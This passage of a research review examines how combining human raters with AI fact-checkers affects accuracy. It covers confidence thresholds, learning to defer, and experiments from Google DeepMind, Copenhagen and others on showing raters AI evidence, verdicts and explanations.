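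Steyvers and colleagues required a human-machine pair to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines, and found that this happens only within a fairly narrow band of differences in ability. Jain and colleagues used a less demanding test, comparing the hybrid with a single AI rater. Running that rater 50 times is a poor substitute for adding a second AI, since runs of one model are likely to share many errors. A developer would want to know whether a different AI fact-checker could do better than 71.3% on the 280 sentences.

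Yáñez and colleagues found that people could still help language models that slightly outperformed them. Neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, had to tell the real abstract of a study from one with altered results. Adding a human improved every team of models when a formula weighted each judgment by confidence. Without this weighting, teams with a human were not significantly better than teams without one. The researchers avoided the strongest models available because a far superior AI might leave people nothing to add.

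Both methods combine a human and an AI judgment on every item, so they use more information than a threshold does but save no human work. Like a threshold, they have the advantage that no person has to decide how much weight to give the AI's opinion. In the mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), combining the human's and the AI's knowledge helps less when the two overlap, but the AI's input can make decisions worse only if the person uses it badly.

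### How reliable is the gain?

Jain and colleagues picked the 0.62 threshold because it was among those that gave the highest accuracy on the 1,918 sentences, then reported accuracy on the same sentences. This tends to exaggerate the gain, because chance is part of what makes a threshold look best, and the p-value of 0.012 doesn't account for this choice. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for setting the threshold. A range of thresholds beat the AI alone, which makes it less likely that the gain was purely chance.

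The size of the gain is uncertain. If human and AI errors on the 280 sentences were independent, the net gain of 30 sentences would have a standard error of about 11. The true improvement could then plausibly be between 0.4 and 2.7 percentage points, even before allowing for the choice of threshold.

A later wave of the study provides a partial check, using fresh ratings from unaided people. With the same 0.62 threshold, accuracy was 90.3% by majority vote and 89.7% with individual ratings. The best threshold for majority votes in that wave, 0.7, gave only 90.4%. So the result does not depend on one particular set of human ratings. However, the sentences and the AI's ratings were the same as before, and the raters had more practice by then. A proper test would fix the threshold in advance and apply it to new sentences.

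The paper also gives two figures for the accuracy of the first-wave majority vote, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the human majority was 3 points behind the AI instead of 7, and was correct on about 87% of the high-confidence sentences instead of 82%. The hybrid would still be more accurate than both, and its 89.3% follows exactly from the other published figures, so the inconsistency does not seem to affect the main result.

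Sampling adds some noise to the confidence scores. With about 33 usable runs, a score near 0.62 has a standard error of around 0.08, and a different result in one run can change whether a human sees the sentence. More runs would make the scores steadier but would take more compute.

Whether the method works elsewhere depends mostly on calibration, which Jain and colleagues say developers cannot take for granted. For example, Yáñez and colleagues reanalyzed Steyvers and colleagues' data on image-recognition systems and found that confidence did not improve the combined answers, because the machines' scores clustered near the top of the scale. A threshold would have trouble separating scores so close together. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also notes that Steyvers and colleagues' theory assumes that the abilities and correlations in the model are known. In practice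 developers have to estimate them, which the paper gives as one possible reason why complementarity is hard to achieve in real settings.

### Learning when to defer

Machine-learning researchers have studied similar rules under other names, such as selective prediction, in which an AI system may decline to answer, for a fixed penalty, when it is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues' threshold works this way, with human raters taking over the declined items. The threshold depends only on how likely the AI is to be right and doesn't account for what the humans are good at.

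Learning to defer takes both into account. The system learns from examples that have a gold label and a human answer, and it aims to pass an item on whenever

probability that the human is right > probability that the AI is right

Suppose the AI has a confidence of 0.6 on two sentences, one about common garden plants and one about an obscure tax rule. Suppose also that raters would be right 80% of the time on the plants and 50% on the tax rule. A threshold of 0.62 sends both sentences to the raters, while a well-trained deferral rule sends only the one about plants.

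Such a rule is hard to train directly because the number of errors changes in jumps, which standard training methods cannot handle. Researchers instead minimize a smoother quantity called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if, given enough data, minimizing it also minimizes the number of errors. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) credits Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with a consistent surrogate for deferring to one expert, and later researchers with versions for several experts. Other researchers have shown how to learn the deferral rule after training the AI, which would suit a developer who already has an AI rater.

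*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) suggests passing a language model's uncertain predictions to more specialized models, so the expert need not be human. If those models are more accurate than people on the low-confidence items, hybridization is no longer a reason to pay human raters.

Jain and colleagues object that work on learning to defer treats human ability as fixed. Their own raters' individual accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the last, so a rule trained on the early ratings would have sent people too few sentences later. The objection does not apply to some recent methods, which handle experts who were absent from the training data or who vary over time.

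### Checking the ratings that the AI is sure of

None of these rules sends people a confident AI rating simply to check it. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a design that does. A language model rates every item, and humans rate a random sample, with a known chance of selection for each item. If every item has the same chance, the estimate is in essence

average human rating ≈ average AI rating of all items + average of (human rating − AI rating) in the sample

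The last term measures and removes the AI's bias, so if the AI is a poor judge, the estimate is less precise but still valid.

Kim also works out how many human ratings the design needs. The number depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings predict. If R² is 0.7 and a developer wants the precision of 200 human ratings, 65 human ratings are enough with 2,000 AI ratings, and 100 with 400 AI ratings. Each additional AI rating helps less, and the developer always needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human ratings.

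Like Jain and colleagues, Kim assigns more human ratings to items on which the AI is less reliable, but still assigns some to items on which it is more reliable. In one example with two groups of 500 items and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the cheapest design uses 33 human ratings in the first group and 61 in the second. The saving over an even spread is modest, at most 12.9% in the cases Kim examined.

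This design estimates an average, such as the share of a chatbot's sentences that are accurate. It does not correct individual labels, so it cannot replace hybridization when a developer needs a label for each training example. A developer could still use it to estimate how often the AI is wrong when its confidence is high. That check would need trained fact-checkers, because Kim treats the human ratings as correct. On the 1,638 high-confidence sentences, the majority vote of Jain and colleagues' ordinary raters was less accurate than the AI, so most disagreements between the two would have been the humans' mistakes.

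## Google DeepMind: nine ways to show raters an AI fact-check

When people rated the 280 sentences on which Google DeepMind's AI rater was least confident, their majority vote was wrong on about 80. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a second wave of the study, in which raters could see the AI's fact-checks. It was not obvious that this would help, because the AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, less often than the human raters.

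They considered three outcomes. Raters might follow an AI that was less accurate than they were and do worse. They might realize they were better at the task and ignore the help. Or they might benefit from parts of a fact-check even when its conclusion was wrong, because it also contained search results and genuine quotations, and a visible flaw in the AI's reasoning could help them find the right answer. In her talk, before any results were available, Bridgers had said some ways of presenting a fact-check might be more helpful than others, but also more leading.

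### Ten groups of raters

The second wave had ten separate groups of about 72 people each, from the same pool as before. One group worked without AI help, and the other nine each saw different parts of the fact-check. Every rater could search the web. Jain and colleagues paid for 256 hours of rating per group and spread people who had taken part in the first wave evenly across the groups. They ran a new group without AI help because raters' skill might have changed since the first wave.

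The raters worked on the 611 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower. This set included more than the 280 sentences at or below 0.62, in case AI assistance made it worthwhile to send humans more sentences. The results below are for the 280 unless stated otherwise.

The fact-check had five parts: the search results, the evidence (quotations the AI selected from those results), the explanation, the verdict, and the AI's confidence, given as a label and a percentage, such as "low (65%)". Raters who saw both the explanation and the verdict also saw a verdict on each claim in the sentence. Raters who saw the evidence also saw the search results. Eight of the nine aided groups saw different combinations of these parts. The ninth saw two fact-checks side by side, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

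The AI had produced about 33 usable fact-checks for each sentence, so Jain and colleagues had to choose which one to show. They had trained a reward model on the preferences of the people who wrote the AI's training examples, and they used it to pick the highest-scoring fact-check among those that agreed with the AI's majority verdict. The evidence therefore came from a run that had reached that verdict, and the explanation had to cite every quotation. The choice of quotations could push raters towards the verdict even when it wasn't on the screen.

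A tutorial told all aided raters that the assistant made mistakes and that they should be critical of it. The fact-check appeared in a blue box labeled experimental, with a warning that it could mislead.

In the table, figures marked "about" are calculated from rounded totals or regression results and could be off by a few points. The "full fact-check" has every part except confidence.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
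|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, explanation | about 67–71% | significant gain | loss, not significant |
| Search results, evidence, explanation, confidence | about 67–71% | significant gain | loss, not significant |
| Verdict | about 67–71% | significant gain | loss, not significant |
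| Verdict and confidence | about 68% | significant gain | about 53%, significant loss |
| Full fact-check | 69.8% | 86% | about 45%, significant loss |
| Full fact-check and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46%, significant loss |
| Two opposed fact-checks | 64.9% | about 69%, not significant | about 59%, not significant |

### The overall gain from evidence

Search results with evidence were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). These raters never saw what the AI had concluded, so the gain came from what it had found. (One caption in the paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but only the 67.3% in the text is consistent with the unaided group's scores in the last two columns.)

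The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 11 percentage points, and even that overstates how certain the result is, because Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with the same unaided group and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, raises it to about 0.21. This correction is somewhat too strict when the comparisons share a control group, but the result would not be statistically significant under the less strict standard corrections either.

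Direct comparisons between the forms of help are also mostly inconclusive. Evidence did significantly better than the verdict with confidence (p = 0.043) and the two opposed fact-checks (p = 0.003), but not significantly better than any of the other six. So the experiment doesn't show that evidence gives higher overall accuracy than the full fact-check, or that selected quotations are better than search results alone, although Jain and colleagues conclude that the selected evidence was particularly helpful.

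Even if the 6-point gain is real, it applies to only 280 of the 1,918 sentences (15%). It would add about 17 correct ratings, raising accuracy on the full set by 0.9 percentage points.

### When the assistant was wrong

Splitting the results by whether the AI was right gives a better reason to prefer evidence. When the AI's verdict was right, raters shown evidence were right 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% for unaided raters (p = 0.009). When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, against 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference that was not significant. Jain and colleagues were looking for this pattern, in which assistance improves ratings when the AI is right and does no harm when it is wrong.

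The full fact-check helped more when the assistant was right, raising accuracy to 86%, but significantly lowered it when the assistant was wrong. The size of that loss follows from the overall score. The assistant was right on 60.5% of the sentences and wrong on 39.5%, so if x is accuracy when it was wrong,

0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × x = 69.8

which gives x ≈ 45%. This is arithmetic from rounded figures, but the regression points to a similar value, about 43%. Raters with the full fact-check thus did about 16 points worse than unaided raters on these sentences, and worse than chance, despite all the warnings. Per 100 sentences, the full fact-check produced about 9 more correct ratings where the assistant was right and 6 or 7 fewer where it was wrong.

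Showing raters the AI's confidence did little to prevent this. All 280 sentences had a confidence of 0.62 or lower, so raters who saw the score knew that the AI's verdict was little more reliable than a coin toss. They still did about 16 points worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong.

Jain and colleagues conclude that raters tend to over-rely on the verdict when it comes with an explanation or a confidence score. They found no significant over-reliance when raters saw the verdict alone or an explanation without a verdict. But the difference between the two groups of results is small. When the assistant was wrong, showing a verdict with a confidence score lowered accuracy by about 9 points, which was just significant. The most harmful of the three forms without significant over-reliance lowered it by about 8 points, which was just short of significant. These results therefore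 don't establish that a verdict alone is safe, or that removing the verdict makes an explanation safe.

The finding that evidence does no harm is also uncertain. Given the experiment's typical standard errors, the true effect of evidence when the assistant is wrong could range from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 10.

It also depends on what counts as wrong. Jain and colleagues classified the assistant as wrong if its verdict on the whole sentence disagreed with the gold label, regardless of the quality of the earlier steps. Suppose a sentence makes two accurate claims, and the AI finds good quotations for both but misreads one of them. It will then call the sentence inaccurate, but a rater who sees only the quotations may well get it right. The sentences behind the 64.0% may therefore include many where the evidence was sound, in which case the figure is a poor measure of whether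 raters can resist misleading evidence. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and say that judging the intermediate steps as well would measure over-reliance more accurately.

### When a verdict would be worth showing

The full fact-check beats evidence by 86 − 79.3 = 6.7 points when the assistant is right and loses to it by 64 − 45 = 19 points when it is wrong. The break-even accuracy is therefore

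p* = 19 / (6.7 + 19) ≈ 74%

This is close to the 70% in Si and colleagues' experiment, but both figures are imprecise because they come from rounded numbers. The break-even accuracy would be 83% if the true advantage when the assistant is right were 4 points, and 68% if it were 9 points. The assistant's accuracy on the low-confidence set was below all of these figures, so evidence was the better choice there.

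On sentences where the AI is more accurate, the full fact-check could be better than evidence. But with hybridization, a developer can also accept the AI's own rating of those sentences. Individual raters with the full fact-check are more accurate than the AI alone only if

p × 86 + (1 − p) × 45 > p × 100

where p is the percentage of sentences on which the AI is right, written as a fraction. This holds when p is below about 76%. So the full fact-check would be the best option only where the AI is right between 74% and 76% of the time, a range too narrow to be useful. Below it, evidence is better, and above it, the AI does better without a human. Like the break-even figures, these limits assume that raters' behavior does not change with the AI's accuracy, and majority votes would move them.

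Bridgers had suggested varying the form of help with the AI's confidence. Jain and colleagues later considered a scheme in which raters would see only evidence when confidence was low and the full fact-check when it was medium, and the AI would rate alone when it was high. To explore this, they ran a third wave in which raters saw fact-checks for all 1,918 sentences. Evidence remained the best form of help when they varied the threshold, and the best threshold was never above 0.75, as one would expect from the calculation. When humans rated every sentence, help made them more accurate, but they still did worse than the AI alone. So in this study, help produced complementarity only when combined with hybridization.

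### Two opposed fact-checks

Raters who saw two opposed fact-checks had the lowest accuracy of all ten groups, at 64.9%, although this was not significantly below the unaided group. Jain and colleagues compare this condition to a single-turn debate, in which both sides present their case at once. Seeing both fact-checks did not significantly help raters when the AI's majority verdict was right, or significantly harm them when it was wrong.

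Showing raters two opposed fact-checks instead of one full fact-check raised their accuracy by about 14 points when the majority verdict was wrong and lowered it by about 17 when that verdict was right. Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations had also reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, but the increase was larger here. One full fact-check would give higher accuracy than two opposed ones if the AI were right more than about 45% of the time, and this AI was right more often than that even on the sentences it was least certain about.

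The way Jain and colleagues obtained the two sides may explain part of the difference. ChatGPT had sometimes given raters a clue by failing to argue for the wrong answer. Jain and colleagues took the best-scoring fact-check for each verdict from their AI's existing runs instead of asking it to argue for a given answer. At a confidence of 0.75 or lower, at least a quarter of the usable runs had reached the minority verdict, so they had real fact-checks for both sides. Raters therefore saw genuine quotations supporting opposite conclusions, and neither fact-check gave them a clue by arguing for the other side.

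Jain and colleagues offer two reasons why the opposed fact-checks did not help: the two together were long, and the model had not been trained to argue for both sides. They also suggest that raters may have ignored them. The experiment doesn't test these explanations, and shows only that two ordinary fact-checks side by side were not useful to these raters. A model trained to argue its case, or to point out errors in the opposing one, might do better.

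### More time per sentence, and a bonus for accuracy

All nine forms of help made raters slower. Search results alone added the most time, possibly because raters read them more carefully when they had nothing else. Evidence also added a lot of time, perhaps because raters followed the links to the original pages. Showing the AI's confidence tended to slow raters further, especially when it appeared with an explanation.

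The extra time may partly explain why evidence helped, if raters spent it looking at each sentence more closely. It can't be the whole explanation, because raters with search results alone took the longest and scored only 1.4 points higher than unaided raters. The extra time also makes evidence more expensive, and a developer could spend the same money on more unaided ratings per sentence. In the first wave, taking the majority of about five unaided ratings raised accuracy on the full set by about 5 points. Jain and colleagues do not compare the two options at equal cost.

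They also tested whether paying for accuracy would make raters more careful, because earlier research had found that larger rewards reduced over-reliance. New groups worked without assistance, with evidence, or with the full fact-check. Anyone who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right received a bonus equal to an hour's pay.

The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three groups. Unaided raters scored 68.9% with it and 67.3% without it, while raters with evidence scored 72.4% with it and 73.3% without it. It seemed to help unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, where their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). These sentences tend to be harder for humans too, so extra effort may matter more on them. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the full fact-check.

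When both groups were offered a bonus, evidence raised accuracy by 3.5 points, which was not significant (p = 0.35). Jain and colleagues conclude that the bonus reduced the benefit of help, and they wonder whether their assistant would be useful to better raters. But the 3.5-point gain is not significantly smaller than the original 6-point gain, so the bonus may not have changed the benefit.

The bonus groups can also give a second test of evidence with different raters. The comparison is imperfect because the aided groups worked a week after the unaided one. Still, the true effect may be closer to 3.5 points than to 6, since the 6-point gain was the largest of nine and the largest result in a set tends to be partly luck.

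### How hybridization reached 91.3%

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran a follow-up that collected an average of 6.42 ratings per sentence from 264 raters, all of whom saw search results and evidence. On the low-confidence set, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the unaided majority vote in the first wave.

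When the follow-up's majority votes decided the 280 sentences and the AI rated the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%. The AI alone had reached 87.7%, and a hybrid that used the first wave's unaided ratings had reached 89.3%. The difference between the two hybrids was significant (p = 0.001), and Jain and colleagues present it as the added gain from helping the raters.

That comparison is unfair to the unaided raters. The follow-up was open to everyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments, so some of its raters had practice, whereas the raters behind the 89.3% came from the first wave and had not yet practiced on this study's task. The follow-up also had about one more rating per sentence and no unaided group working at the same time. The 2-point difference could come from practice, the extra ratings or the evidence, and a low p-value cannot separate them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge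 that practice may partly explain the follow-up's high accuracy.

### Raters with practice

The third wave allows a fairer comparison because it included an unaided group alongside three aided ones, all open to the whole pool. Jain and colleagues used an equal number of ratings from each group, an average of 3.61 per sentence. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences, and overall accuracy on all 1,918 when majority votes decided the 280 and the AI rated the rest. In the first column, the figures for evidence and the full fact-check are calculated from other published results.

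| What raters saw | Individual raters on the 280 sentences | Hybrid accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | about 75–76% | 90.5% |
| Full fact-check | about 71% | 89.3% |
| Full fact-check and confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

Unaided raters were now right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave and slightly above the 73.3% that raters with evidence had reached then. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The hybrid that used evidence was 0.2 points more accurate than the unaided one, a difference of about 4 sentences out of 1,918. The full fact-check with confidence significantly lowered individual accuracy, from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

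Half of the 2-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3% therefore appears without any help, even though the third wave had fewer ratings per sentence than the first. Evidence may have contributed to the other half. The follow-up's majority vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence set, while the third wave's figures imply about 80% with evidence and 78% without. A majority of six or seven ratings is usually more accurate than one of three or four, so some of the gap between 84.5% and 80% probably comes from the number of ratings.

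The results support hybridization regardless of how these gains divide. In the third wave, every group of raters, aided or not, was significantly more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences, and all four hybrids scored higher than the AI's 87.7%.

Jain and colleagues attribute the higher unaided accuracy to experience with their task and with other teams' fact-checking tasks. That is plausible, but the design does not separate the effect of practice from other explanations. People who come back for a third wave may have been better or more motivated from the start. The sentences were also the same as before, and some raters may have recognized a few. People could take part in several experiments, so some unaided raters had probably used the assistant before and may have learned from it where to look. If they did, the third wave would understate how useful evidence can be to people who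 have never seen it.

Evidence might help novices more because the AI's searches replace work that a rater could do alone, and raters who have learned to find good sources gain less from those searches. A wrong verdict can still mislead these skilled raters, so the benefit of a full fact-check may shrink faster than the harm as raters improve. The third-wave results fit this account, although nobody has tested it directly.

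These results fit less well with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that human-AI combinations tend to do best where the human is more accurate than the AI. On the low-confidence set, the AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences and the practiced raters were about 14 points more accurate than it, yet seeing the full fact-check with confidence made them less accurate.

Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" and warn that help that works for one group of raters may not work for another, or even for the same people later on. They suggest building assistants that teach raters to check facts better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up that Jain led, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) point out that the study covers only one domain and one type of task, so it is also unknown how far the results apply beyond fact-checking. To separate the effect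 of practice from that of evidence, researchers could randomly assign new raters to work with or without evidence and follow both groups as they gain experience. If the evidence group is ahead only at the beginning, a developer could use evidence to train new raters, then stop showing it to save the extra time it takes.

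## Verdicts with the evidence one click away

In the Google DeepMind study, raters coped best with the AI's mistakes when they saw its evidence but not its verdict. Chatbots that cite sources usually show the answer and put the sources behind a link. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied a similar arrangement at the University of Copenhagen. Every participant saw an AI system's verdict on a claim and could open the documents behind it with one click.

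Warren and colleagues recruited 208 people through Prolific and gave them all the same eight claims from professional fact-checking websites such as Snopes and Full Fact. One was that a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories. The assistant, a mid-sized open model called Qwen2.5-14B, gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. It was right on four claims and wrong on four. Its certainty was above 50% for two of the right verdicts and two of the wrong ones, and below 50% for the other four. Two short excerpts from web documents stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them.

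Three groups of about 70 people saw different text next to the verdict:

- **Verdict explanation:** the parts of the documents that led the AI to its verdict.
- **Uncertainty explanation:** the parts that made the AI more or less certain of its verdict.
- **No explanation:** a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty score.

Participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of claims, and for each claim they chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Warren and colleagues had first asked participants whether each claim was true or false, but in three trial sessions people often read the documents and ignored the AI, because the documents were enough to settle the claim. The new question, with a limit of five minutes per claim, drew attention back to the AI. This made the experiment a better test of reliance, but it no longer measured how often people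 reach the right answer, which is what a developer most wants to know.

### How often people used right and wrong verdicts

| What participants saw | Used the prediction, AI right | Used the prediction, AI wrong | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
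| All participants | 73.4% | 35.7% | 64% |

Participants used the AI's prediction about twice as often when it was right as when it was wrong. The type of explanation did not significantly affect either rate.

A developer could use people like these participants to filter out some of the AI's wrong verdicts. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, compared with a third of the verdicts participants used. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would use about 70 of every 100 verdicts, and about 5% of those would be wrong, compared with 10% of all verdicts. They would send the other 30 for more research, even though 24 of those would be correct.

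The certainty score influenced people even though it could not help them. They used 62.6% of the predictions with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of the rest. Warren and colleagues had balanced certainty across correct and incorrect predictions, and the AI's average certainty was slightly higher on the four claims it got wrong (57%) than on the four it got right (52%). Paying attention to certainty would have been sensible if the score had been calibrated.

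The uncertainty explanations contained a better clue to whether a verdict was wrong. Each gave three reasons why the AI was more or less certain. In the published materials, 11 of the 12 reasons for the wrong verdicts lowered the AI's certainty, compared with 4 of the 12 for the right ones. But people who saw these explanations used wrong verdicts only 3.4 percentage points less often than people with no explanation. Some found the explanations hard to understand, and one called the AI "very contradictory and confused" but apparently didn't take this as a reason to reject its verdict more often.

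### What the experiment can say about evidence

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let participants evaluate the AI's output successfully, whichever explanation they saw. The experiment can't establish this, because every group had the documents. People may have rejected wrong verdicts because of what they read, because the claims sounded implausible, or because "do more research" was the safe choice, since someone who chose it every time would never have used a wrong verdict. Participants who chose more research also said whether they thought the AI was wrong or just needed more information, but the paper doesn't report how many gave each answer.

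The documents also made the AI's errors unusually easy to spot. For example, the AI judged it true that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, but according to one of its two documents, not all of them do. It also judged it true that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain without a rainbow armband at the Euro 2020 football tournament. According to one document, only three captains wore such armbands, and the tournament had 24 teams. In all four cases where the AI was wrong, a careful reader could see that it had misread the evidence. Errors would be harder for raters to catch if the AI's search had found misleading documents or missed the relevant ones, as happened with some of the Wikipedia passages in Si and colleagues' experiment.

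Warren and colleagues also suggest that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can check the evidence. The results are consistent with this but too imprecise to confirm it. People with verdict explanations used wrong predictions 4 points more often than people with no explanation. If all judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −4 to 12 points, which includes an effect as large as the 11-point loss Si and colleagues observed when they added explanations to passages. The experiment had only four wrong verdicts, so the result may also depend on those particular claims.

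Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names and asked participants to assume that all the documents were reasonably reliable, so participants could not judge a document by its source. Many complained about this. Some tried to guess a source's quality from the document's format, or trusted a document more because it contained statistics. The wording of both tea-bag documents reveals that they came from companies that sell plastic-free tea bags. A rater checking a chatbot's answer would want to take that into account, but the experiment doesn't show how well people do so.

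### How often people open the evidence

All but three of the 208 participants opened some evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, the AI's explanation in 51.8%, and its verdict in 41.1%.

People who saw explanations did less of this checking. Among those with no explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 57% and 55% in the two groups that had one. Because Warren and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, the explanations probably caused the drop. The explanations quoted the documents, so some participants may have felt they had already seen the relevant parts.

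People who trusted the AI more also reported using its explanations more (r = 0.26) and the evidence less (r = −0.29). These correlations are weak and don't show whether trust leads people to check less or the reverse. The paper's correlations between trust and use of the AI's predictions are inconsistent. The correlation is positive for all participants together (r = 0.43) but negative in each of the three groups, which is hardly possible when average trust was about the same in all of them.

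Far fewer people follow links to outside pages. Warren and colleagues cite rates of 10% to 28% from two earlier studies. The higher figures come from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with an AI's help. Each person received links with four of the AI's answers. They clicked on at least one link in 22% to 28% of cases, depending on whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation. 189 people never clicked on a link, and only 45 (15%) clicked on a link with all four answers.

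One likely reason is that checking took less effort in the Copenhagen study, where the documents were short excerpts that opened in the same window. Warren and colleagues add that their explanations referred directly to the documents and that fact-checking may have felt more important than answering questions. Participants may also have been doing what they thought the researchers expected. In a smaller study from the same paper on reliance, 16 participants had to think aloud while a researcher watched, and the rate of clicking on sources was higher, at 63.8%.

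People who clicked on links did better, especially when the AI was wrong. In those cases, they were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click and 19.5% for people without links. (These figures are low because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.) People who clicked also took about twice as long, 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08. They chose whether to click, so part of their advantage may come from being more careful in general.

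The experiment randomly varied whether the AI's answer came with links, an explanation, both or neither. Adding an explanation to links raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.9% when the AI was right and lowered it from 31.8% to 23.1% when it was wrong. Adding the explanation therefore raises overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. That threshold is lower than the roughly 70% at which explanations began to outperform passages in Si and colleagues' experiment, but here the alternative was links alone, which most people never opened.

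### Making people think before they accept a verdict

Making evidence easier to open does nothing for people who have already accepted the verdict. Cognitive forcing tries to prevent this by interrupting quick judgments at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions:

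- **On demand:** the AI's suggestion appears only if the person asks for it.
- **Update:** the person decides alone, then sees the suggestion and can change the answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient, which was clearly visible on the plate. Other participants had no AI, or saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The figures for when the AI was right are calculated from the other two columns.

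| Form of help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | about 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | about 67% | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did far worse than without any AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also seem to have used the AI's correct suggestions less. Showing the suggestion immediately is better when the AI is right more than about 79% of the time, although rounding alone could put that figure between 75% and 84%. No form of help brought people close to the AI's own accuracy of 75%. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which one a developer should use.

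Forcing also has drawbacks. People found these designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Si and colleagues' raters spent about a minute on each claim when they had an explanation, so a 30-second wait would make each rating take about 50% longer.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people more if they enjoy mental effort, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found both the right ingredient and the best substitute rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effort, and from 3% to 6% among the others. For the ingredient alone, the two groups improved almost equally, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy effort and from 9% to 26% among the others.

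### Evidence for and against each answer

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough. He imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller writes that cognitive forcing merely makes Bluster pause before speaking, and the explanation still concerns only the AI's preferred answer.

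His alternative, evaluative AI, follows Prudence. The system may rule out unlikely options but doesn't have to recommend one. The person picks a hypothesis, sees the evidence for and against it, and can then examine another. In Miller's example of a doctor diagnosing a skin lesion, the system narrows seven diagnoses to three. For one of them, it lists the lesion's location and color as evidence in favor and its asymmetric shape as evidence against.

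Miller bases this on research into how experts decide. In one study of trainee anesthesiologists, those who fixed on an early diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The best formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it. An assistant that only gives reasons for its own answer does not help with that search.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. Participants judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as its age and location. For each feature x and price category h, the system calculated a weight of evidence:

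weight = log [probability of x if h is true / probability of x if h is false]

A feature that is four times as common among high-priced houses as among others is evidence for "high", and a feature that is less common among high-priced houses is evidence against it. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence weights for that prediction, while another saw the weights for all three categories and no prediction. The second group made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong predictions, but it under-relied on the AI slightly more.

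However, the AI's prediction was the category with the highest total weight, so people could work out the prediction by adding up the weights. That extra step may have been enough to make them think. Quotations from web pages can't be added up this way, and a rater has to decide what each one proves.

It is also unclear how much of evaluative AI would carry over to fact-checking. With only two possible verdicts, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so there are few hypotheses to explore. Google DeepMind already gave some raters something similar by showing them quotations without a verdict, but those quotations came from the fact-check that produced the AI's verdict.

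Miller recommends his approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to think about, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. Rating thousands of sentences involves decisions at scale, although his approach might be worth the effort for the few sentences on which an AI rater has low confidence. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

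### Writing the criteria first

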